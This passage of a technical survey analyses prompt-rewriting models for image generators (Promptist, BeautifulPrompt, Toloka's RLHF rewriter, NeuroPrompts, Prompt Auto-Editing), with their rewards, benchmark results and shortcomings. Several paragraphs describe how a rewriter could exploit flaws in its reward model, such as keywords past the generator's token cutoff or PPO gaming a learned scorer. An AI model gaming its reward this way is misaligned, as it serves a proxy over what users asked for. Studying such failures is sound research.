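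For each user prompt, the rewriter produces eight candidates by diverse beam search. Ordinary beam search builds a text token by token and keeps the most probable partial versions at each step, so the results are often nearly identical. The diverse version lowers a token's score if other candidates have already used it at the same position, which makes the candidates differ more. The training procedure then picks one of the eight at random, and the rewriter learns from it.

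Using beam search departs slightly from the theory, because the gradient formula for reinforcement learning assumes that the model samples rewrites in proportion to its own probabilities. Beam search favors the most probable rewrites, so rare keywords may have been tested less than popular ones.

Hao and colleagues noticed that very long rewrites sometimes produced beautiful but misleading pictures, especially when the input was as short as an image label. This is plausible because every token influences the image, so fifty words of style can outweigh a one-word subject. To control this, they set the maximum length at each step to a random number between 15 and 75 tokens. With a limit of 15, an eight-word caption leaves room for only a couple of keywords, so the rewriter has to learn to do well with short additions too. The upper limit also suits Stable Diffusion, whose text encoder takes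 77 tokens, including a start and an end marker.

Stable Diffusion then generates three images from the chosen rewrite, and the program averages their scores. A batch of 256 rewrites takes 768 images, not counting the ones from the user prompts. PPO makes four passes over each batch to update the rewriter. The value model, which predicts the reward, is a second copy of the fine-tuned GPT-2, with separate weights so that rewriting prompts and predicting rewards don't compete for the same ones.

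The reinforcement learning stage ran for 12,000 steps and took two and a half days on 32 V100 GPUs, or 1,920 GPU-hours, compared with 12 for fine-tuning. Hao and colleagues evaluated the final checkpoint rather than selecting the one that scored best.

### A worked example

The table gives average scores on 256 DiffusionDB prompts that Hao and colleagues held back from training. The CLIP score always compares the image with the plain user prompt. The engineered prompts are the ones DiffusionDB's users wrote, with their keywords.

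| Prompt sent to Stable Diffusion | Aesthetic score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| User prompt | 5.47 | 0.28 |
| The user's engineered prompt | 5.87 | 0.26 |
| Rewrite after fine-tuning only | 6.15 | 0.25 |
| Promptist's rewrite | 6.26 | 0.26 |

Leaving out the KL penalty, Promptist's reward works out like this:

aesthetic gain = 6.26 − 5.47 = 0.79

relevance = 20 × 0.26 − 5.6 = −0.40

total = 0.79 − 0.40 = 0.39

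The same calculation for the unchanged user prompt gives zero, since it has no aesthetic gain and its CLIP score is right at the threshold. Promptist scores about 0.39 higher, although its images match the request less well. The penalty for lost relevance offsets roughly half of its aesthetic gain.

An aesthetic gain of 0.79 is large. Promptist's average image would score at least 6.25, a level reached by only about one in 800 of the web images that Schuhmann scored.

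The calculation is approximate, partly because the table rounds CLIP scores. An average of 0.26 could be anything from 0.255 to 0.265, which puts the relevance term between −0.5 and −0.3. The real reward also applies the threshold to each image before averaging. If one image scores 0.31 and another 0.25, their average of 0.28 would give no penalty. But the first image gets 0 and the second gets −0.6, so the average relevance term is actually −0.3.

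The reported rewards confirm that this happens. Hao and colleagues report an average reward of −0.30 for unchanged DiffusionDB prompts. An unchanged prompt has no aesthetic gain over itself, so the entire −0.30 is relevance penalty, even though the average CLIP score is 0.28. Promptist's average reward is 0.06, an improvement of 0.36, which is close to the 0.39 from the rough calculation.

These rewards also cast doubt on the paper's claim that reinforcement learning improved relevance. Hao and colleagues base that claim on the CLIP score, which rose from 0.25 after fine-tuning to 0.26 for Promptist. Subtracting the aesthetic gain of 0.68 from the average reward of −0.01 after fine-tuning leaves a relevance term of −0.69. The same subtraction for Promptist gives −0.73, so the relevance penalty grew slightly if both sets of figures describe the same images. The apparent rise in CLIP score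 might be mostly rounding, or it might come from images that were already above the threshold. Either way, on these prompts reinforcement learning increased the reward by raising the images' aesthetic scores.

### What reinforcement learning added

The next table shows the gain in average reward over the user prompt, first with fine-tuning alone and then with reinforcement learning added. Each kind of prompt has 256 examples. The figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5 are differences between the averages that Hao and colleagues report.

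| User prompts | Fine-tuning only | With reinforcement learning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable Diffusion 1.4** | | | |
| Lexica, main content | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Lexica, main content and some keywords | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Lexica, main content rephrased | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Lexica, whole prompt rephrased | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| DiffusionDB | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| COCO captions | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
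| **Stable Diffusion 1.5** | | | |
| Lexica | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| DiffusionDB | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| COCO captions | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.21 |

Reinforcement learning helped on every kind of prompt, though a difference of 0.01 is too small to be meaningful. In most rows, more than half of the improvement had already come from imitation, which took three hours of training on text and used no scores.

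Hao and colleagues emphasize the 71% increase on COCO captions, from 0.28 to 0.48, compared with 24% on DiffusionDB. They call COCO "out-of-domain" and take the result as a sign that reinforcement learning generalizes well. COCO was out-of-domain for the fine-tuning stage, which used only Lexica prompts, but the reinforcement learning stage used 600,000 COCO captions. The rewriter had therefore already been trained on plain captions of this kind, though not on the test captions themselves.

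The rephrased Lexica prompts are better evidence that training on one kind of prompt helps with another. Reinforcement learning didn't use any Lexica prompts, yet it raised the improvement on the rephrased main content from 0.44 to 0.63. However, the fine-tuning stage had already prepared the rewriter for this kind of input.

How much reinforcement learning contributes is uncertain. On DiffusionDB prompts, it added 0.07 with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.22 with the closely related version 1.5. Promptist did about equally well with both, so the difference comes almost entirely from how well the model did with fine-tuning alone. A single percentage such as 24% could easily have been much higher or lower.

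Promptist also beat the engineered prompts. On Lexica, the users' own keywords raised the reward by 0.30 over the main content, and Promptist raised it by 0.47. On DiffusionDB, the figures were 0.09 and 0.36. The users' smaller gain on DiffusionDB fits the researchers' observation that Lexica's prompts work better, which is why they used Lexica for fine-tuning. The comparison favors Promptist because it was trained to raise the same scores used to judge it, while the users were trying to get pictures they liked, possibly in a style that the aesthetic predictor scores poorly.

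Short prompts gained the most when Hao and colleagues sorted the test prompts by length. The average reward rose from −0.48 to −0.02 for prompts of up to ten tokens, and from −0.22 to 0.06 for those of more than 40. Long prompts already give the generator more detail. The starting value of −0.48 again consists entirely of the relevance penalty, so the shortest prompts matched their images least well according to CLIP. That may be because a few words can't match a whole picture very closely, in which case the fixed threshold of 0.28 penalizes short prompts more than detailed ones.

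They also used a language model to group the prompts into five clusters by meaning. The reward rose by 0.33 to 0.50 in every cluster, so the average gain doesn't come from just one subject.

### Two rewrites

Promptist repeated the user prompt "The roof is wet from the rain" and added "intricate, elegant, highly detailed, digital painting, artstation, concept art, smooth, sharp focus, illustration". It also repeated "Cats dancing in a space club" and added "digital painting, artstation, concept art, soft light, hdri, smooth, sharp focus, illustration, fantasy". The term "hdri" refers to a technique for capturing a wide range of brightness.

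The rewritten prompts for a wet roof and a party of cats in space share six of nine keywords, even though the subjects have little in common. The differences suit the subjects to some extent, since "fantasy" goes with the cats and "soft light" might suit a club. All four sample rewrites that Hao and colleagues illustrate with pictures include "artstation", though the one for a passing train has a shorter list of keywords, with "hyperdetailed" and "8 k".

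In both examples, Promptist only added a list of keywords to the user's prompt. It gave no further detail about the scene, such as the roof tiles, the puddles or the cats' clothes. It also kept all of the user's words, although half of its fine-tuning pairs had a rephrased input and so required some rewording. Most of the six short fixed keyword lists that the researchers tried for comparison also raised the reward, but by less.

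Microsoft's sample code for the released model adds "Rephrase:" after the user's text, the same cue used in fine-tuning, and searches for the most probable rewrite of up to 75 tokens. The search involves no randomness, so the same request always gets the same keywords.

This code sets the length penalty to −1.0, while Hao and colleagues give 1.0 in the paper. In the software library that the code uses, a negative value favors shorter outputs, so anyone who copies the code may get fewer keywords than the researchers did in their tests.

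### Tests by other groups

In *PEO*, Margaryan, Wan and Tuytelaars (2025) reran Promptist on the same 256 DiffusionDB prompts to compare it with their own method, which adjusts a prompt's numerical form and leaves its words unchanged. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, Promptist raised the aesthetic score from 5.8 to 6.4 and lowered the CLIP score from 0.28 to 0.27. Both changes were in the same direction as in the original tests but somewhat smaller. The researchers' own method reached an aesthetic score of only 6.1, so they had no obvious reason to inflate Promptist's result.

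The effect carried over to SDXL Turbo, a newer generator not used in Promptist's training. The aesthetic score rose from 6.6 to 7.0 on the DiffusionDB prompts and from 5.7 to 6.9 on COCO captions. The CLIP score fell by 0.01 in both cases.

Margaryan and colleagues also scored the images with HPSv2, the preference model trained on contractors' choices. HPSv2 was not part of Promptist's reward, so it is a more independent check. On the DiffusionDB prompts, the score stayed at 0.26 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and at 0.27 with SDXL Turbo. On COCO captions with SDXL Turbo, it fell from 0.28 to 0.27.

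That result is disappointing for a rewriter that raised the aesthetic score by more than half a point, but scores rounded to two decimal places can't rule out a worthwhile improvement. HPSv2 scores cover a very narrow range, and even switching from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the much newer SDXL Turbo raised the average by only 0.01. HPSv2 also depends on both relevance and looks, so a gain in one may have canceled a loss in the other.

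A drop of 0.01 or 0.02 in CLIP score is hard to interpret. *VisualPrompter* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a more concrete measure of the loss. It uses 1,060 prompts from the DSG benchmark, which splits each prompt into yes-or-no questions about whether a particular object, property or relation is in the picture. Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that can read images, answered all 8,182 questions. The table gives the percentage it answered "yes".

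| Generator | User prompt | Promptist's rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 67.5 | 65.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 72.1 | 68.7 |
| Flux-dev | 79.1 | 76.9 |
| Janus-Pro | 79.5 | 78.0 |

Promptist lowered scores with all four generators, by 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points. On a second benchmark, TIFA, it lowered scores with three generators and raised them by 1.2 points with Janus-Pro. The researchers attribute the losses to irrelevant keywords that clash with the rest of the prompt. They also note that Promptist leaves the original description unchanged, so it can't fix a phrase that the generator has trouble with.

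On Flux-dev, the share of "yes" answers fell most on the prompts that DSG takes from DiffusionDB, from 68.9% to 61.4%. This may be because many DiffusionDB prompts already ask for a particular style, and Promptist's keywords conflict with it. Unfamiliar input is an unlikely explanation, since DiffusionDB was one of the main sources of Promptist's training prompts.

These losses are modest, about one requested detail in 40 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. They are also unsurprising, because the reward allows the rewriter to trade relevance for beauty, and CLIP measures only roughly whether each detail is present.

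### Artwork and portraits

Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their Lexica prompts were a biased sample. Most of them named one or more artists, so the rewrites tend to produce artwork rather than realistic photographs. Portraits were also more common than other subjects. The researchers thought that reinforcement learning could reduce these biases, but that balancing styles and subjects from the start would have been better.

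The broader mix of prompts in the second stage, nearly half of them captions of ordinary photographs, probably helped reduce the bias toward portraits. The bias toward artwork is harder to remove because almost nothing in the reward corrects it. A digital painting of a wet roof matches "The roof is wet from the rain" about as well as a photograph does, so the relevance term has little effect. The aesthetic predictor gives many paintings high scores, and the KL penalty, if it has any effect here, keeps the rewriter close to the style it learned from Lexica. After reinforcement learning, the model's sample rewrite of the roof prompt still included "digital painting", "concept art" and "illustration" in one list.

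To improve Promptist, the researchers proposed using a larger language model and putting human feedback directly into the reward. They suggested the second change after three annotators generally preferred Promptist's images to those from plain user prompts but showed a weaker preference for them over those from engineered prompts.

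## BeautifulPrompt (2023), which scores a prompt without drawing the image

Promptist's reinforcement learning required about 9.2 million images, with three images per rewrite and 256 rewrites in each of 12,000 steps. In *BeautifulPrompt*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran this stage without generating any images. They trained two language models to predict, from the text of a prompt, the scores that its images would get. The rewriter, also called BeautifulPrompt, learned from these predictions. The team came from Alibaba Cloud and South China University of Technology, and Alibaba added the rewriter to its cloud service.

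### Pairs made from DiffusionDB

DiffusionDB has users' prompts and the resulting images, but no plain versions of the prompts. Cao and colleagues first sorted the prompts into low and high quality by simple rules, such as their length and whether they contained certain tags. They then made pairs in three ways:

- BLIP, the image-and-text model, captioned the images of high-quality prompts, and the caption served as the plain prompt.
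- ChatGPT summarized high-quality prompts in ten words or fewer. Its instructions were to ignore adjectives, artists and words such as "8k".
- ChatGPT expanded low-quality prompts into richer ones of up to 50 words, with a list of suggested style keywords.

Next they removed prompts that were sexual, otherwise unsuitable for work, or not in English. They also removed pairs whose two texts differed too much in meaning, according to a sentence-comparison model, and pairs whose engineered prompt had a low aesthetic score. For the first two methods, they could score images already in DiffusionDB. The expanded prompts had no images, so they used a text-only reward model to estimate the scores.

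The table describes the 143,000 pairs that remained, with the count of expanded prompts from the published version by Cao and colleagues.

| Method | Pairs | Aesthetic score | Text similarity | Length of plain prompt | Length of engineered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT summary | 134,000 | 6.23 | 0.71 | 39.8 | 194.5 |
| BLIP caption | 7,000 | 6.23 | 0.67 | 44.9 | 177.7 |
| ChatGPT expansion | 2,000 | 5.70 | 0.76 | 52.4 | 501.4 |
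| All | 143,000 | 6.22 | 0.71 | 40.3 | 197.8 |

The lengths must be in characters, since ten-word summaries can't average 40 words. An engineered prompt is therefore about five times as long as its plain version.

Filtering by aesthetic score removed many prompts that had produced dull pictures, which fine-tuning would otherwise have weighted as heavily as the rest.

Summaries make up 94% of the pairs, and they often omit content as well as style. In one of the paper's examples, the original prompt describes Angelina Jolie as Salome and lists eight artists, but ChatGPT's summary is only "Angelina Jolie portrait". A rewriter trained to recover the original from this summary has to invent both the role and the style.

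### Fine-tuning

The rewriter is a 1.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, an open multilingual language model. It is about nine times the size of Promptist's GPT-2 but still small. Cao and colleagues wanted it to respond quickly online, and a Chinese-language article by Alibaba Cloud adds that a small model kept costs under control.

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the model for four passes through the pairs, in batches of 64. They found that some overfitting helped the later reinforcement learning, whereas Hao and colleagues had picked a slightly underfit checkpoint for Promptist.

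### Reward models that read only text

One reward model predicts PickScore, the preference model's rating of how well an image suits a prompt. To make its training targets, Cao and colleagues generated eight images from each engineered prompt with different random seeds and averaged their PickScores. The other reward model predicts the LAION aesthetic score. Both learn by minimizing a squared error:

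L_ps = average of (r_ps(x, y) − PS)²

L_aes = average of (r_aes(y) − AES)²

Here PS and AES are the scores of the actual images, and r_ps and r_aes are the predictions. The published formulas start with a minus sign, which must be a misprint, because minimizing them would make the predictions worse. The PickScore model receives both the user prompt x and the rewrite y. The aesthetic model receives only the rewrite, so its score can't reflect whether the rewrite still describes what the user wanted.

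The final reward is a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = α · r_ps(x, y) + (1 − α) · r_aes(y), with α = 0.7

Promptist's reward had a separate penalty for images that matched the request poorly. BeautifulPrompt relies on PickScore to measure that match, although PickScore also depends on how good the image looks.

Replacing the image generator with two text models means each training step takes much less computation, but the targets for those models still require images. *PRISM* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a later rewriter, mentions that BeautifulPrompt's training data come with PickScores. If Cao and colleagues made eight images for each of the 143,000 pairs, they needed about 1.1 million. Their reinforcement learning used about 160,000 rewrites, which would have required 1.3 million images at eight per rewrite. On that estimate, a single run saves little. The saving comes from repeated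 runs, because the researchers can reuse the same reward models for every new setting.

The errors of the text models can add to those of the scorers. PickScore and the aesthetic predictor are imperfect measures of what people like, and the reward is only a prediction of the scores they would give. The rewriter could learn wordings that raise the predicted score even if the resulting images score poorly. For instance, Stable Diffusion's text encoder cuts a prompt off at 77 tokens, but the reward models accept up to 384, so a keyword near the end of a long prompt might raise the predicted score without changing the image.

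This problem can grow during training, as the rewriter's prompts become less like the ones the reward models learned from. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that using several models to build the data and train the rewriter may cause errors to accumulate.

### Reinforcement learning

The last stage uses PPO to maximize this reward minus a KL penalty. Promptist fixed the penalty's weight at 0.2. BeautifulPrompt starts the weight at 0.05, raises it when the rewriter is further from the fine-tuned model than a target distance, and lowers it when the rewriter is closer. This controls the distance more directly than a fixed weight does.

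Training took 5,000 steps with batches of 32 and a learning rate of 0.000005. Two-thirds of the rewriter's parameters stayed frozen, which also limited how much training could change it. All the experiments ran on a single server with A100 GPUs.

### Better scores for looks, worse for relevance

To test BeautifulPrompt, Cao and colleagues set aside 2,000 low-quality prompts, generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and scored the images against the original prompts. They compared it with ChatGPT and with MagicPrompt, a popular model trained on 80,000 Lexica prompts to continue a user's prompt. HPS is the predecessor of HPSv2.

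| Method | PickScore | Aesthetic score | HPS | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 20.74 | 5.50 | 0.197 | 0.27 |
| MagicPrompt | 20.11 | 5.79 | 0.193 | 0.22 |
| ChatGPT | 20.73 | 5.92 | 0.198 | 0.25 |
| BeautifulPrompt, fine-tuning only | 20.42 | 6.03 | 0.197 | 0.23 |
| BeautifulPrompt, full | 20.84 | 6.52 | 0.203 | 0.24 |

The full model raised the aesthetic score by 1.02 points, a very large gain on this scale. Fine-tuning contributed 0.53 points and reinforcement learning 0.49. Reinforcement learning contributed a larger share here than in Promptist, where fine-tuning alone accounted for 0.68 of a 0.79-point gain, though the two groups used different test prompts.

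These scores come from generated images, so the rewriter did more than exploit errors in the text models. The models' predictions were good enough that training the rewriter on them improved the image scores.

PickScore improved much less. Fine-tuning lowered it by 0.32 and reinforcement learning raised it by 0.42, for a net gain of 0.10. If these values are used directly in the formula for preference models, a gain of 0.10 means a person would pick the rewritten prompt's image about 52% of the time. The ten experts who compared the images for Cao and colleagues favored the rewrites by a wider margin.

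Each score's effect on the reward depends on how much the score varies as well as on its weight. PickScore had the larger weight, 0.7, but if the reward models kept the original scales, it contributed only 0.07 points to the full model's improvement over the original prompts, while aesthetics contributed 0.31. Measured from the fine-tuned model, where reinforcement learning began, PickScore accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement, largely because fine-tuning had lowered it.

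HPS is a useful check because it was not part of the reward. BeautifulPrompt raised it from 0.197 to 0.203, while ChatGPT's rewrites reached only 0.198.

### Did the rewrites keep the meaning?

The CLIP score fell from 0.27 to 0.24. Cao and colleagues consider this a small loss and conclude that BeautifulPrompt "well preserves the semantics" of the original prompts.

Promptist's reward formula gives a rough idea of how much the drop in CLIP score matters. The formula would subtract 0.2 points for a score of 0.27 and 0.8 points for a score of 0.24, so the rewrites would lose 0.6 points for relevance and gain 1.02 for aesthetics. The net gain would be 0.42 points, less than half of the aesthetic gain.

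In their VisualPrompter experiments, Wu and colleagues also tested BeautifulPrompt more directly, on the DSG and TIFA benchmarks, and the results contradict the claim. The table again shows the percentage of "yes" answers to questions about the requested details.

| Generator | DSG, user prompt | DSG, BeautifulPrompt | TIFA, user prompt | TIFA, BeautifulPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 67.5 | 47.9 | 75.0 | 50.9 |
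| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 72.1 | 49.6 | 80.4 | 53.6 |
| Flux-dev | 79.1 | 51.5 | 87.9 | 57.4 |
| Janus-Pro | 79.5 | 55.3 | 85.7 | 62.0 |

With Stable Diffusion 1.5, BeautifulPrompt lost about one in five requested details on DSG, while Promptist lost about one in 40. A second judge, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, gave nearly the same results. DSG may exaggerate the loss somewhat, because a missing object's color and position also count as missing.

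On the DSG prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average score from the aesthetic predictor still rose from 5.30 to 5.97.

Most of the loss of relevance seems to happen in the rewriting. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, Wu and colleagues also measured a CLIP score of 0.317 between the rewritten prompts and their images, slightly above the 0.315 for original prompts and their images. The generator followed the rewritten prompts about as well as the originals, but the rewritten prompts no longer described everything the user had requested. They reach a similar conclusion from the prompts themselves, reporting that BeautifulPrompt tends to leave out critical information.

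The benchmark prompts may be an unfair test for a rewriter trained on plain prompts of about 40 characters. With Flux-dev, some of the worst losses were on DSG's long descriptions, where "yes" answers fell from 89.1% to 45.7%, and on prompts that ask for text in the picture, where they fell from 83.3% to 40.1%. But length can't be the whole explanation, because "yes" answers for Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 81.8% to 56.3% on COCO captions, which are usually only about ten words long.

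Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriter sometimes ignores part of the original prompt or writes a meaningless new one, which they blame on the training data. They say the images don't fit the request in "a few cases", but the benchmark results suggest that this happens far more often.

One of BeautifulPrompt's showcase examples contains a small failure of this kind. The rewrite changes the "sparkling chemicals" that a panda scientist is mixing to "glowing and disinertchemicals", and "disinertchemicals" isn't a word. In another example, "a majestic sailing ship" becomes "a massive sailing ship".

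An explicit penalty for changing the request might have helped. Alibaba Cloud's article in Chinese describes a different reward, a weighted sum of a text-only aesthetic score and a consistency score that compares the user prompt with the rewrite. The paper uses PickScore instead of the consistency score. Both give the released model the same name, so it is unclear which reward was used to train the weights that other groups downloaded and tested.

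### The same keywords again

BeautifulPrompt turned "Astronaut rides horse" into "Astronaut riding a horse" and added "fantasy, intricate, elegant, highly detailed, artstation, concept art, smooth, sharp focus, illustration". Eight of these nine keywords are also among the nine that Promptist added to the wet roof prompt, in the same order. BeautifulPrompt's rewrite of the panda prompt contains all nine of Promptist's keywords in order, with "fantasy" in front.

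The two rewriters used different language models, fine-tuning data and relevance rewards. But Lexica and DiffusionDB both collect prompts that people wrote for Stable Diffusion, so the shared list most likely came from those users. The aesthetic predictor was part of both rewards and may have reinforced the list. Five of the six example rewrites that Cao and colleagues print mention ArtStation.

### What each reward contributed

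Cao and colleagues also trained variants of the rewriter with parts of the reward removed and plotted the aesthetic score and PickScore every 1,000 steps.

Training with the PickScore model as the only reward also raised the aesthetic score, but training with the aesthetic model alone did not raise PickScore. Combining the two rewards raised both scores faster and more steadily than using either alone.

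This fits what Kirstain and colleagues found when they used PickScore to choose the best of 100 images for a prompt. For 68.5% of prompts, its choice had a higher aesthetic score than the image chosen by a version of CLIP. A rewriter that raises PickScore will therefore often make prettier pictures. Raising the aesthetic score doesn't necessarily raise PickScore, because the aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, and a picture can become prettier while matching the request less well.

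In the last variant, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor scored real images directly, without the text models. Training was unstable and the gains were small. Cao and colleagues think that a reward model needs to understand language to guide a language model well.

Random starting noise is another plausible explanation, because it can give a good rewrite a low reward by chance. A text model trained on many prompts with a squared error learns to predict something closer to the average reward, and it always gives the same rewrite the same reward. Direct scoring can work, since Hao and colleagues trained Promptist that way, but they averaged three images per rewrite and used batches eight times as large, which would have reduced the effect of noise.

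### Other generators

Cao and colleagues also tried the rewriter with Deliberate, Dreamlike and Realistic Vision, three other models in the Stable Diffusion family. They report that the rewrites made Deliberate's images more beautiful in most cases, but they support this with sample pictures and give no scores.

Tang and colleagues later ran BeautifulPrompt on its own 2,000 test prompts with two much newer generators. The first row repeats the original result for comparison, and each cell gives the score before and after rewriting.

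| Generator | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5.50 to 6.52 | 0.27 to 0.24 | 20.74 to 20.84 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | 6.11 to 6.29 | 0.282 to 0.272 | 21.22 to 21.09 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 6.13 to 6.20 | 0.285 to 0.249 | 20.78 to 21.51 |

The aesthetic gain shrank from a full point to less than 0.2. Both newer generators already score above 6 with plain prompts, so keywords may have less to improve. But Wu and colleagues measured a larger gain with Flux-dev, another recent generator, whose score rose from 5.77 to 6.48 on the DSG prompts.

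PickScore fell slightly with one generator and rose considerably with the other, so the benefit evidently depends on which model draws the picture. BeautifulPrompt trained its text-only reward models to predict the scores of one generator's images. A new generator would require new images and new reward models, or at least a check that the old predictions are still accurate.

### Use on Alibaba's platform

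Alibaba offers BeautifulPrompt as a plug-in for its hosted version of Stable Diffusion WebUI, a program for making and editing images in a browser. The plug-in still came pre-installed in March 2026, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Deploy Stable Diffusion web UI*.

The service also has a second version of the rewriter, which Cao and colleagues trained on a larger dataset. Alibaba recommends the first version for single objects and the second for complex scenes. According to Alibaba PAI's model documentation, *BeautifulPrompt-v2*, the second version can also use brackets and numbers to change how much weight the generator gives a word. Its instruction includes a requirement, missing from the first version's, to make sure "there is a correlation between the input and output".

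Alibaba Cloud's *Deploying AI art with SDWebUI* lists a setting of five rewrites per request. The user picks one, edits it if they want to, and sends it to the image generator. Someone who asked for a panda can skip a rewrite that leaves it out, so dropped content does less harm than in a system that sends its only rewrite straight to the generator.

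## Rewards built from human choices, 2023 to 2024

BeautifulPrompt used PickScore for part of its reward, so it depended indirectly on people's choices between images. Hao and colleagues had suggested training a reward model directly on human feedback for Promptist. Toloka, the crowdsourcing company whose workers had ranked the keyword sets of 2022, built such a model in 2023. Two other teams used PickScore unchanged in the rewards for NeuroPrompts and Prompt Auto-Editing.

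### Toloka's rewriter

Pavlichenko (2023) describes Toloka's system in *Improving Text-to-Image Models by Prompt Engineering with RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Its rewriter, GPT-2 Large, has 774 million parameters, between six and seven times as many as Promptist.

For fine-tuning, the team collected prompts that people had sent to Stable Diffusion bots on Discord and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to extract a plain description from each one. At first the training loss covered both the description and the engineered prompt, and the model started every prompt with the word "ilya". The team fixed this by calculating the loss only on the engineered prompt.

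Next, the fine-tuned model wrote three prompts for each description. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated four images from each of these and four from the original human-written prompt. Toloka's workers saw the description and the images from two of the four prompts side by side, and picked the better-looking set. They made 135,400 comparisons over 3,919 prompts. If 3,919 is the number of descriptions, each of the six possible pairs of prompts got almost six judgments on average.

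The reward model is DistilRoBERTa, a small language model. It reads the description and an engineered prompt and returns one number. Like BeautifulPrompt's reward models, it never receives an image. Training compares two prompts, a and b, for the same description. The usual formula for preference models turns their scores into p, the predicted probability that a worker prefers the images from a. The loss is then:

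loss = −t · log p − (1 − t) · log(1 − p)

Here t is 1 if the worker preferred a and 0 if not. When p is 0.73, the loss is 0.31 if the worker chose a and 1.31 if the worker chose b, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes.

The trained model predicted 63% of the choices in the validation set, compared with 50% for random guessing. Pavlichenko considers this adequate because the task is subjective and workers disagree with each other. That may be right, depending on how much they disagree. If 65% of workers preferred the same side on every pair, a model that always picked the majority's favorite would match only 65% of individual choices, and a model that matched 63% would be picking the favorite on 93% of pairs. If 75% of workers agreed, a model that matched 63% would be picking the favorite on only 76% of pairs. The article doesn't include an agreement rate, so the model could be nearly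 perfect or fairly mediocre.

Scorers that do receive the image also have trouble with this kind of comparison. *DPOK* (2023), a paper on training image generators by reinforcement learning, reports that ImageReward matched 65% of people's choices on complex prompts from real users and 86% on prompts that tested only whether an object had the right color.

In the last stage, PPO trained the rewriter to raise the predicted reward. Training was very sensitive to its settings and worked best with a low learning rate and a low initial weight on the KL penalty. A low weight makes it easier for the rewriter to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

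The predicted reward rose considerably. Pavlichenko warns that this "does not necessarily mean that the model is perfect or even improving", because PPO could be exploiting the reward model's flaws. The article shows some attractive sample pictures but doesn't compare the rewriter before and after PPO, though Toloka could have asked the same workers to choose between the two versions. Without such a test, it's unclear whether the 135,400 comparisons improved the images.

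### NeuroPrompts

To build NeuroPrompts, Rosenman and colleagues at Intel Labs fine-tuned GPT-2 on 600,000 complete prompts from DiffusionDB. The system keeps the user's text and continues it, so they didn't need prompt pairs. For reinforcement learning, they took another 400,000 prompts and cut each one at its first comma, assuming that style keywords come after it. This crude rule would reduce "a dog, a cat and a parrot on a sofa" to "a dog".

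The reward is the improvement in PickScore:

reward = PickScore(x, image from y) − PickScore(x, image from x)

As before, x is the user prompt and y is the rewrite. There is no separate term for aesthetics or relevance. The KL penalty has the same weight as Promptist's.

Unlike other prompt optimizers, NeuroPrompts writes the final prompt with NeuroLogic, a search method that looks for probable text that also meets a list of conditions. Rosenman and colleagues set six conditions, for style, artist, format, perspective, "boosters" and "vibes". Each condition is a list of keywords, and the prompt must contain at least one from every list. Users can select keywords themselves, such as "Claude Monet" for the artist, and can also ban words from the prompt.

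The available formats include "courtroom sketch", "US patent" and "captured on CCTV". "Trending on artstation" appears twice among the boosters.

If the user leaves a field blank, the program fills it with five random keywords from that category, and the rewriter has to use one. This should keep the rewriter from adding the same suffix to every request, but a user who asks for a wet roof and leaves the fields blank also gets an artist's name in the prompt.

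The table gives average scores from the aesthetic predictor on 100,000 other DiffusionDB prompts.

| Prompt sent to Stable Diffusion | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|
| User prompt (text before the first comma) | 5.64 |
| Full human-written prompt | 5.92 |
| Fine-tuning only | 6.02 |
| Fine-tuning and constraints, no PPO | 6.05 |
| Fine-tuning and PPO, no constraints | 6.22 |
| Full NeuroPrompts | 6.27 |

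The full system scored 0.63 points above the shortened prompts and 0.35 above the human-written ones. As with Promptist, imitation produced more than half of the gain. PPO added about 0.2 points and the constraints added at most 0.05, so giving users control over the style did not lower the average score.

PPO raised the aesthetic score by 0.2 points even though the aesthetic predictor wasn't part of its reward. Promptist was trained on the predictor directly, and its reinforcement learning stage added only 0.11 on DiffusionDB prompts. The test prompts differed, so the comparison is loose, but a reward based on PickScore evidently works well for raising the aesthetic score.

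Rosenman and colleagues also report an average PickScore of 60%, meaning that the PickScore model gives the rewritten prompt's image a 60% chance of being the one a person prefers. They describe this as a 20-point improvement because the other image gets 40%, but it is 10 points above an even chance. The figure is a prediction by the model that supplied the reward, not a count of people's choices. They don't report it for fine-tuning alone or for the human-written prompts, so it's unclear how much PPO raised the score. They also didn't measure CLIP scores.

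### Prompt Auto-Editing

Some Stable Diffusion users control how strongly a keyword affects the image by giving it a weight. Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a rewriter to set these weights and choose the denoising steps in which each added word applies. They presented the method, Prompt Auto-Editing, in *Dynamic Prompt Optimizing for Text-to-Image Generation* at the computer vision conference CVPR.

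The rewriter keeps the user's prompt and adds words with two settings each. In the paper's main example, the user asks for a portrait of a forest goddess, and the rewriter adds two words:

| Added word | Active range | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| beauty | 0.5→0 | 0.75 |
| esoteric | 1→0.5 | 0.5 |

The range specifies when the word is active during denoising, counting down from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished image). Mo and colleagues used 10 denoising steps. For the first five, the generator receives the description of the goddess plus "esoteric" at half strength. For the last five, "beauty" at three-quarters strength replaces "esoteric".

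The rewriter can apply a word during the whole process, the first half or the second half, and give it a weight of 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 or 1.5. The program multiplies the word's vector from the text encoder by that weight, then rescales all the vectors to keep their overall mean the same. This takes almost no extra time, but it requires access to the generator's internals, so a commercial service that accepts only text couldn't use these prompts.

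#### Training

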